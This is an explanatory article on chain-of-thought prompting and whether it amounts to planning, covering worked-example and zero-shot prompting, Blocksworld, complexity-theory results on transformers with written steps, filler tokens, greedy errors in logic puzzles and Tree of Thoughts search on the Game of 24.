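# Chain-of-Thought Prompting as a Planning Method

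## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what planning requires

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The prompt alone produces these steps, without further training. The user either puts a few solved problems before the question or adds a cue such as "Let's think step by step". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) introduced the name and the version with solved problems. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu et al., 2022) introduced the cue.

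People often call the steps in a chain of thought a plan. AI researchers use "planning" more narrowly, to mean finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. How closely a chain of thought fits this definition depends partly on how language models produce text.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole text x of n tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

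$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The software can take the most probable token every time or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, in which case the same question can lead to different texts. Either way, a wrong token stays in the text and influences every later one, though the model can write a correction further down.

Each token also gets a fixed amount of computation, because the model has the same number of layers whatever the question. A model that has to answer at once therefore cannot use more computation on a harder problem. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gave this as one reason why the models of that time failed at long addition and at predicting the output of short programs. It proposed the scratchpad, the forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate results before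 answering. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86. Each extra token adds another round of computation, and the model can reread its earlier results. Nye and colleagues also hoped that writing each value as a definite symbol would keep small errors from building up.

They mostly trained their models to write scratchpads, using 100,000 examples for addition. But they also tried showing a large model just four examples in the prompt, and its share of correct answers on evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. Wei and colleagues used this second approach but had the model write ordinary sentences instead of a fixed notation.

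### One question in four forms

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with an arithmetic question: if a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, how many does it have now? A user can put this question to a model in four ways, which differ only in the text around it.

| Form | Text before the question | Text after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | None | "The answer is" |
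| Direct answering with examples | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he? The answer is 11. | None |
| Few-shot chain of thought | The same tennis-ball question, then: 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. | None |
| Zero-shot chain of thought (the cue) | None | "Let's think step by step" |

In Wei and colleagues' illustration, the model outputs 27 apples when given only the tennis-ball question and its answer. When also given the steps, it calculates 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and outputs the answer 9. A question shown with its steps and answer is a worked example, while "few-shot" means that the prompt contains a few examples, with or without steps. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for almost all their arithmetic tests, where accuracy rose in the largest models.

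A worked example shows the model what the steps should look like and how to finish, since each ends with a sentence beginning "The answer is". The cue "Let's think step by step" does neither, so Kojima and colleagues prompted the model twice. The first prompt produced the steps. The second contained the question, those steps and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number. They used the same cue for arithmetic, questions about dates and tracking shuffled objects. It raised accuracy on many of these tasks, though on arithmetic it helped less than a good set of worked examples.

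Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, put the method into symbols. Let x be the question and y the answer. In direct answering the model draws y from p(y | x). With a chain of thought it first draws the steps z₁ to zₙ, one after another, and then the answer:

$$z_i \sim p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

For the apples, z₁ is "23 − 20 = 3", z₂ is "3 + 6 = 9" and y is 9. The formula has the same form as the one for tokens. Each step depends on earlier steps but not later ones, so an error in z₁ would give z₂ the wrong starting number. In practice, the model writes the steps and the answer as one continuous text, with no fixed boundaries between the steps.

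Chain-of-thought prompting is often combined with self-consistency, which samples many chains for one question and takes the most common answer. This protects against a single chain that happens to go wrong, but each chain is still generated in the same way and cannot use results from the others.

### What planning requires

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) gives its rules. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put a block down on the table, or stack it on another block. It can pick up or unstack a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. It can stack a block only on a clear block.

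One of their problems has three blocks. B starts on A, and A and C start on the table. The goal is a tower with B at the bottom, A in the middle and C on top.

The list of facts that hold at a given moment, such as "B is on A" and "the hand is empty", is the state. An action changes the state, and its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the hand can perform it. Unstacking B from A has three: B is on A, B is clear and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds B and A is clear. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is valid if the preconditions of every action hold when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. This plan is valid:

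| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack B from A | The hand holds B; A and C are on the table, both clear |
| 2 | Put down B | All three blocks are on the table and clear |
| 3 | Pick up A | The hand holds A; B and C are on the table, both clear |
| 4 | Stack A on B | A is on B; C is on the table |
| 5 | Pick up C | The hand holds C; A is on B |
| 6 | Stack C on A | C is on A and A is on B, as the goal requires |

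A computer program can check any such plan by following the actions in order, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

The difficult choice comes at step 2, when the hand holds B and the rules allow it to put B on the table or on C. Stacking B on C is a mistake because C belongs at the top of the tower and would end up at the bottom. It looks just as good at first because A can then go on B, so half of the goal holds after four actions. Lookahead means working out the later consequences of a step before committing to it. Here it would mean noticing, before putting B down, that C has to move later and must therefore stay clear.

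Backtracking means returning to an earlier state after a dead end and trying another branch. A planner that has built the wrong tower on paper can go back to the point where the hand holds B, put B on the table instead, and end up with a plan of six actions. A planner that cannot go back has to take the tower apart as part of the plan, which then runs to twelve actions. It can still reach the goal because the hand can undo every move in Blocksworld. In a problem with irreversible moves, the wrong choice at step 2 could put the goal out of reach. Lookahead and backtracking can partly replace each other, because a planner that looks far enough ahead rarely has to go back, and one that can go back easily can try out moves without looking as far ahead.

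GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, wrote the six-step plan above as a chain of thought after reading two worked examples. For each action, it wrote the current state, a reason and the resulting state. The reason was always that the action's preconditions held, which explains why the hand was allowed to put B on the table but not why that was better than putting it on C. In both worked examples, the first block taken off a tower also went onto the table, so GPT-4 could have found the right move by imitation alone. A valid plan is therefore weak evidence of lookahead when the problem is this small and the examples are this similar to it.

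### Calculation, outline and search

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, divide planning into two tasks. The first is knowing which actions exist and what they do, and the second is ordering them so that they achieve the goal without interfering with each other. They argue that most reported cases of language models planning, such as wedding plans and recipes, mainly require the first. An example from Wei and colleagues fits this description. The plan for a robot asked to bring something that isn't a fruit is to find an energy bar, pick it up, find the user and hand it over. The steps are in a sensible order, but none interferes with a later one.

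People use the phrase "planning with chain of thought" for at least three different activities. The simplest is writing out the steps of a calculation, as with the apples. The model has to get each step right, but it has hardly any choice about which step to take.

A second activity is writing an outline and then carrying it out. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, found that the plain cue led GPT-3 to leave out a necessary step in 12 of 100 arithmetic problems. They replaced it with an instruction to understand the problem, "devise a plan" and carry it out step by step. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. The outline gives the later steps something to follow, but the model writes it from left to right, and the instruction does not ask the model to compare it with other outlines or test whether it will work.

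When the first idea fails in the Blocksworld problem, the planner has to search among alternatives. It considers several possible next steps, judges where each one leads and drops the bad ones. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, neither a scratchpad nor an ordinary chain of thought keeps alternative states available for this search. Yao and colleagues add a separate program that stores several partial solutions and has the model propose and rate the next steps.

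### Prompted chains and trained chains

A reasoning model is a model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought without being prompted to. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, its researchers sampled 16 responses from a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They rewarded right answers and the correct format, and gave the model no human-written reasoning to copy. As training went on, the model wrote longer responses and increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one case, after squaring an equation twice, it wrote "Wait" and started again from the original equation.

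*Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the difference between short and long chains of thought. In a short chain, the kind that prompting usually produces, the number of steps has a small upper limit, each step leads only to the next one, and no step occurs twice. The long chains of reasoning models can have far more steps, branch, and return to an earlier step. When the model returns to an earlier step, it writes that the attempt has failed and continues from that step, with the failed attempt still in the text.

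The line between the two is not sharp. By 2024 ordinary chat models often wrote out their steps on reasoning problems without a cue, as *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) notes, though these chains were usually shallow and linear. But the difference still affects what a prompt can do. A reasoning model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before its answer, according to OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models*, and OpenAI does not show users this text in full. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against telling such models to "think step by step", because they already do so and the instruction can make results worse. The 2022 evidence about the cue therefore comes from a different kind of model than those that now write the longest chains.

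### Three views and what divides them

Wei and colleagues did the most to establish the view that writing out steps improves a model's reasoning, because it breaks a hard problem into easier ones and allows more computation for each. Yao and colleagues hold that a single chain is too local for planning because it follows one path without comparing branches or backtracking. The results with reasoning models support a third view, that one chain can contain its own search if the model has learned to write down alternatives, check them and return to earlier steps.

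The views lead to different expectations on five points:

- whether written steps lower the error rate, or add new places to go wrong;
- whether worked examples teach the model a procedure, or a bare cue does much the same;
- how far ahead a model has worked out its answer before it writes the first step;
- how well models do on planning problems such as Blocksworld, especially as these get larger;
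- how faithful the chain is, which means how far the written steps report what actually led the model to its answer.

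## The view that written steps make models reason better

The first argument that written steps improve reasoning is that models answer more accurately when they use them. Wei and colleagues tested few-shot chain-of-thought prompting on five families of language models: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. To compare it with direct answering, they used the same eight example questions and answers without the steps.

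The main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A model's size in the table is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct answering | Few-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
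| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Codex | Not published | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The best earlier result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model to check its answers. PaLM scored higher with eight examples in its prompt.

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters. That threshold is approximate, since the method tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, but the smallest models did get worse. Writing steps does little for a model that gets the individual steps wrong. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM wrote 4 × 6 = 24, while the largest version first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8.

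The gains also depended on how many steps a problem takes. On word problems with several steps, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 91.7%, while on one-step problems it fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%. GPT-3 had little room to improve on one-step problems, but LaMDA started at 73.2% on them and still gained only 3 points, compared with 37 points on the longer problems, where it started at 7.6%. This is what one would expect if the written steps themselves cause the gains.

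Results outside arithmetic were more mixed. With written steps, PaLM improved from 68.6% to 77.8% on yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, but GPT-3 dropped from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. The results were more striking on a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Although all the worked examples had two words, PaLM got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right, while direct answering failed on both.

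### Three altered prompts

To find out which feature of the chain helps, Wei and colleagues changed the worked examples in three ways. In one version the model wrote only an equation before its answer. In another it wrote a row of dots, one for each character of that equation. In the last it gave the answer first and the steps afterwards. These are LaMDA's scores on GSM8K, on SVAMP (an easier set of word problems) and on last letters:

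| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 5.8% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | Not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 77.5% |

The equation version tests whether the chain helps only because it includes the right equation. That explains most of the gain on SVAMP but none of it on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points at ping-pong in 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for only an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which confuses minutes with points and is also miscalculated. When it wrote in sentences, it worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. The sentences seem to have helped it work out what to calculate.

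Placing the reasoning steps after the answer tests whether worked examples help only by helping the model draw on relevant knowledge. If they did, the order would not matter, because the examples contain the same information either way. But accuracy fell back to the level of direct answering, because the model could not use steps it had not yet generated. The benefit must therefore come from steps that the model generates before the answer.

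The dots were used to test whether extra tokens help by themselves, since each one adds another round of computation. The dots did not help, and Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain the method's success. This test is weaker than the other two because a row of dots as long as an equation is usually shorter than a chain of sentences, so the model got less extra computation than real steps would have provided. The result also covers only models from 2022, and some later ones behave differently.

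### Why a written step adds computation

A theoretical argument explains why dots and words might differ. These models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations they can do one after another. Within a layer, a transformer handles all the tokens of the text at once, but each layer needs the output of the one below. A written token gets around this limit because the model reads it back in at the bottom layer and can continue from that result.

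Parity is the standard example. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. With written steps, the model can go through the digits x₁, x₂ and so on, and keep a running value p that starts at 0:

$$p_i = (p_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 2$$

For 101101, the running values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The last is 0, so the number of 1s is even. Each step needs only the previous value and one new digit. Without written steps, the model has to combine all the digits within its fixed number of layers.

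Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned this idea into theorems by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT). Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, which stores each number with a fixed number of bits, can do no more without written steps than a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size. Such circuits cannot compute parity once the string is long enough. With written steps the result is very different:

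$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n)]$$

Here n is the input length. The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve, and the right side is the set that a transformer can solve with about T(n) written steps. In the proof, each written token records the output of one gate. To write the next token, the transformer looks up the two values that the next gate needs and combines them. Parity needs about one gate per digit, so a chain of about that length is enough. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, on the order of 10 steps for 1,000 digits, does not let the transformer solve parity.

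The result for direct answering depends on the number of bits being fixed. If the precision can grow slowly with the length of the input, a transformer can in principle count the 1s and solve parity without written steps. Li and colleagues found that even a one-layer transformer could learn parity. Parity therefore clearly illustrates how a chain works, but not every transformer needs a chain to solve it.

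Tracking five cups through repeated rearrangements seems to need serial work. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the previous one, and nobody knows how to shortcut the sequence with a circuit of fixed depth. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the level of guessing among five positions. The transformers solved the task when they wrote out the steps. The researchers also tried supplying the intermediate results as extra training targets without letting the transformers write them down. This helped much less than writing them, both on cup-tracking and on other problems that seem to need serial work, so the advantage of written steps does not come only from richer training data.

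### What the theorems prove and assume

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit grows with the length of the chain:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class for fixed-depth circuits whose gates can also take majority votes |
| About log n | Slightly more at most; they found no concrete problem where it helps |
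| About n | Also every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass over the input, such as tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results use the more generous assumption about precision, under which parity is solvable directly. The positive results also assume an idealised transformer. Each of its attention heads, the parts that look up earlier tokens, divides its weight equally among some tokens and ignores the rest, and its layers rescale their inputs in a slightly unusual way. The claim that direct answering cannot do the same rests on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but none of these sources proves, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that allows circuits to get deeper as the input grows. The limit on direct answering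 has held up under different assumptions. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

The theory also covers mathematics closer to what people ask of language models. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, using remainders so that every number fits in one token. Under the same conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If the transformer writes its working in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers are enough to evaluate the expressions and four are enough to solve the equations. In the paper's experiments, transformers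 that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those that learned to write the steps solved the problems consistently.

One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples is deciding whether a list of one-way links contains a route from one place to another. This applies to planning because, if the places are states and the links are actions, a route is a plan. A transformer can run a standard algorithm for this problem in about n² steps, but it probably cannot solve the problem by answering directly. However, this bound is relative to the size of a map that the prompt gives in full. A Blocksworld prompt gives only the rules and the starting position, and the number of possible states grows so quickly with the number of blocks that a chain exploring them all would soon be far too long to write.

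All these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and they do not guarantee that training finds that setting or that a prompt brings it into use. Work on learning addresses part of this gap. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of a hidden subset of the digits. Learning takes a very large number of updates when the training data has no intermediate results, but only one when the correct partial parities are supplied at each step. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the theoretical case to parity over all the digits and again finds a much better guarantee for learning with steps than without.

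The proofs show that direct answering fails once inputs get long enough, but a GSM8K word problem takes only a handful of steps. They do not show that a large transformer has too few layers for five steps of arithmetic. They also support adding serial steps without requiring those steps to be text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes transformers that add serial steps by running the same layers repeatedly on their internal values, without writing anything.

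### When dots do help

Dots add tokens but carry no intermediate results. The software could insert them all before the model starts, and the model would then process them in parallel. They let each layer do more computation without adding sequential steps. Li and colleagues think this explains why the dots failed in 2022. It cannot be the full explanation, because extra parallel computation helps on problems that split into many independent parts.

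Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a task of this kind in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The model gets a list of digit pairs and has to decide whether any three add up to a multiple of 10 in both positions. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Each dot can hold the sum of one pair of entries, and the next layer can check all the sums at once for a matching third entry. A small transformer trained with dots solved a harder version, with 12 three-digit entries, 100% of the time. One trained to answer immediately got 66%, which is close to guessing.

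The transformer learned this only when half of its training examples contained written chains that listed the sums of the pairs in a fixed order, so that no entry depended on another. When it trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%. The dots also gave no benefit when the written chains were more like human working, with later steps depending on earlier results. Pfau and colleagues also showed that a transformer stays inside TC⁰ even with many dots, so dots cannot replace written steps on the cups problem if the usual conjecture holds.

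At that time commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from such filler tokens. Later ones do, without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post from 2025, reports that adding a sequence of counting numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics with no written working. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger effects in two open models. Their problems included small systems of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. (Here da is 81, so the answer is 164.) With filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Another large model, Qwen 3, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

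Brauer and colleagues then read intermediate values, such as the 81, from the models' internal states at the filler positions. When they replaced those states with ones from a different question, the model's answer changed about a third of the time, so the model was using what it had stored there. In a chain of thought, each value appeared in the internal states just before the model wrote it, whereas with filler the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions.

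These results show that the 2022 finding does not hold for language models in general. Extra tokens can help even when they have no meaningful content, and part of the benefit of a chain of thought in a recent model may come from its length. In theory, the words still matter when each step needs the result of the previous one, as when a planner works out the state after each move.

### The argument from local experience

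Many questions that benefit from written steps involve hardly any calculation. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but a page about France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model's training data therefore often links France to Paris and Paris to its climate, but rarely links France directly to the climate of Paris. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use the two common links.

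In symbols, the model knows A and has to judge how likely C is. If B lies between them, and A has no influence on C except through B, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose A is overnight snow, B is the closure of a mountain road, and C is the cancellation of the morning bus. Weather reports mention snow and road closures together, and travel notices mention closures and buses together, but no text mentions snow and buses. After snow the road closes 90% of the time. The bus company cancels 80% of buses when the road is closed and 10% when it is open. The chance of a cancellation after snow is therefore

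$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$

A model that has never seen snow and buses together has no basis for answering 73% directly. It would naturally fall back on how often the bus is cancelled in general. If it snows on 20% of nights, and the road closes on 10% of the other nights, the road is closed 26% of the time and the overall cancellation rate is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.1, or about 28%. Reasoning through the road closure can get closer to 73% even if the learned probabilities are slightly wrong. If the model has learned that the road closes on 85% of snowy nights instead of 90%, and that the bus is cancelled 75% of the time when the road is closed instead of 80%, it still arrives at about 65%.

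Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables in a row, where the training data only show neighbours together. They assume that training pulls every estimate somewhat towards treating all values as equally likely, and that the probabilities meet a symmetry condition. For two variables that are not neighbours, the direct estimate is then 1/k, where k is the number of possible values. Estimating through the variables in between gives a mixture of the true probability and 1/k, which is closer to the true probability on average.

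They then tested the idea on small transformers in artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample showed a few variables from one neighbourhood, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. For those pairs, the transformers did much better when they first chose other variables and wrote values for them than when they guessed directly. The direct guesses tended towards the overall rate, as in the bus example. The advantage nearly vanished when the training samples showed almost all the variables at once. When the researchers picked unrelated variables for the transformers to fill in, the results were no better than direct guesses.

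Combining local data with written steps also made training more efficient. Models that guessed directly after training on complete samples, which included the tested pairs, needed over three times as much training to reach the same accuracy.

The advantage holds for an average over several chains. In the bus example, a chain containing "the road is closed" leads to an estimate of 80%, and one containing "the road is open" leads to 10%, so no single chain gives 73%. In the experiments, estimates from one or two chains were worse than direct guesses, but estimates from more than three were better. Prystawski and colleagues compare this averaging to self-consistency.

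They consider their account most relevant to zero-shot chain of thought, where the model has to find its own steps, and less relevant to prompts with worked examples. They attribute the method's strength in the zero-shot case to locality: each step is a short inference that the training data cover well, and the chain joins these steps into an inference that the data never showed. In their artificial worlds, the transformers often wrote many more variables than they needed, with little effect on accuracy, because writing down the value of one variable does not change the others. In Blocksworld, by contrast, a move changes what the hand can do next, so a step that looks sensible on its own can still put the goal further away.

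## The view that a single chain is too local to plan

Prystawski and colleagues treat locality as the strength of a chain of thought, but critics such as Yao and colleagues see it as the reason a chain cannot plan. The model writes one continuation at each point, and the procedure has no step for comparing it with others, looking ahead to judge where it leads, or going back if it fails.

The formula for a chain does not by itself prove the critics right. The probability of a first step equals a sum over everything that could follow it:

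$$p(z_1 \mid x) = \sum_{z_2, \dots, z_n,\, y} p(z_1, z_2, \dots, z_n, y \mid x)$$

A model that gave probability only to complete, correct solutions would give none to a first step that cannot lead to a solution, so it could write a plan from left to right without considering alternatives. The objection to a single chain must therefore be that real models have not learned such probabilities, and that they score a step highly when it looks plausible at that point, regardless of where it leads. This is an empirical claim, and it needs a test that separates taking a correct step from choosing a useful one.

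### Valid steps in a useless direction

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built such a test from logic puzzles called PrOntoQA. A program generates each puzzle from a small hierarchy of categories, so another program can translate the model's sentences back into logic and grade every step. In one puzzle, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. Fae is a cat, and the model has to decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The correct chain goes from cat to carnivore to not herbivorous. After "Fae is a carnivore," the model could also infer "Fae is a mammal," which is valid but does not help answer the question.

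Saparov and He graded each step on three properties:

| Property | Question | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the step follow from earlier statements? | Every carnivore is a cat |
| Atomicity | Does it apply a rule only once? | Fae is a cat, so Fae is a mammal (this skips "carnivore") |
| Usefulness | Does it belong to the proof of the answer? | Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal |

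They also divided valid steps into two kinds. A strictly valid step uses only the rule that the puzzles are built on. For example, if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. A broadly valid step needs a further rule, such as one for combining two general statements to conclude that "cats are mammals".

They ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each on models from the GPT-3 family, with eight worked examples in every prompt. Each question required a proof of one, three or five steps. Some questions used real categories and true statements, some used real categories and false statements ("All mammals are cats"), and some used invented categories such as "wumpus". Only the most capable model, a version of InstructGPT (GPT-3 with further training on human feedback), did better than chance.

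In the five-step puzzles with invented categories, 93.2% of this model's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Yet in the proofs that failed, the first error was most often a valid step that didn't help reach the conclusion. In smaller models, the first error was more often an invalid step or a skipped one. Greater size had removed most of the errors within steps, so the main cause of failure was now the choice of which step to take.

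One failed proof shows how this happens. The model was told that Alex is a zumpus and asked whether Alex is hot. It correctly moved up four categories to "Alex is a dumpus". The puzzle included the rule that dumpuses are not hot, which settles the question, but the model instead wrote that dumpuses are vumpuses, which was true but didn't help answer the question. Two steps later it reached the top of the hierarchy, invented a rule that led back to the bottom, and finished with "Alex is feisty. True".

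The model could have recovered from a wrong turn of this kind at any time, because deduction only adds facts and "Alex is a dumpus" was still in the text. It sometimes did, and some of the correct proofs contain useless steps. But the longer a chain had strayed from the correct proof, the less often it returned.

Saparov and He then tried two other prompting methods on five-step puzzles with invented categories, where the model had found a valid proof 54.5% of the time. Self-consistency with 40 chains per question gave 56%. They also wrote worked examples that showed depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes, returns to the last fork and tries another. Prompting with these examples gave 55%. Each trial had only 100 questions, so the margin of error was about 10 points either way, and a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

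The self-consistency trial also suggests why more sampling does not help. In one puzzle the model gave a wrong proof an average probability of about 98% per token, and the correct proof only 95%. Choosing the most probable chain overall would select the wrong proof here.

With real categories and true statements, the model did much better, and five-step proofs were no harder than three-step ones, because it could use facts from its training to skip steps. The weakness therefore appears mainly when the model has to work out a proof using only the information in the puzzle. The study covers a single rule of inference and models from 2022, but later models still have some of the same difficulty. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested reasoning models on planning proofs and found that accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems passed a certain complexity.

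### The Game of 24

In PrOntoQA a useless step does no lasting harm, but it can in the Game of 24, which Yao and colleagues chose as their main test. The player must combine four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24.

With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. If the player starts with 4 + 9 = 13 instead, the numbers left are 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so the player has to go back and choose a different first step. Both first steps are correct arithmetic, and neither looks better until the player considers which numbers it leaves.

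Yao and colleagues took 100 fairly hard games from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them. They gave GPT-4 five worked examples, each with three intermediate equations. With this chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 solved 4.0% of the games, compared with 7.3% when it answered directly. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, and only about one in ten of the rest ended in a correct answer.

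Their alternative, Tree of Thoughts, leaves the search to a separate program, which works with GPT-4 as follows:

1. The program shows GPT-4 the numbers that remain, and GPT-4 proposes several possible next equations. For 4, 9, 10 and 13 these could include 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 + 9 = 13.
2. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 rates each set of leftover numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It tries a few combinations and uses common sense, for instance that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. The program asks for each rating three times.
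3. The program keeps the five candidates with the best ratings and discards the rest.
4. It repeats the process from each of the five until it has three equations.

This is breadth-first search, which moves every surviving branch forward by one step before it takes any of them further. In symbols, let S_t be the set of partial solutions that the program keeps after t steps, and G(s) the equations that GPT-4 proposes from partial solution s. Then

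$$S_t = \operatorname{top}_b \{\, [s, z] : s \in S_{t-1},\; z \in G(s) \,\}$$

where top_b picks the b candidates with the highest ratings. The ratings provide lookahead. With b = 5, the program also has alternatives in reserve when one branch fails, although it never brings back a candidate that it has discarded.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Direct answering | 7.3% |
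| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answering, then up to 10 revisions after being told of errors | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Tree of Thoughts, one branch kept | 45% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, five branches kept | 74% |

When the program kept only one branch, it committed to a single equation at each step and could not go back, just like a chain, but it still solved 45% of the games. Most of the improvement over a plain chain therefore came from comparing candidates and judging where they led, and a smaller part came from keeping several branches.

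"Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the 100 chains is right, so it assumes that something outside the model can recognise a correct answer. If every chain had a 4% chance on every game, 100 chains would almost always include a success:

$$1 - 0.96^{100} \approx 0.98$$

The actual figure was 49%, so the successes must have clustered in some of the games. In about half the games, GPT-4 failed to find a solution in 100 fresh attempts. As in PrOntoQA, the model seems to have been consistently biased toward the wrong steps, and repetition alone does not correct that.

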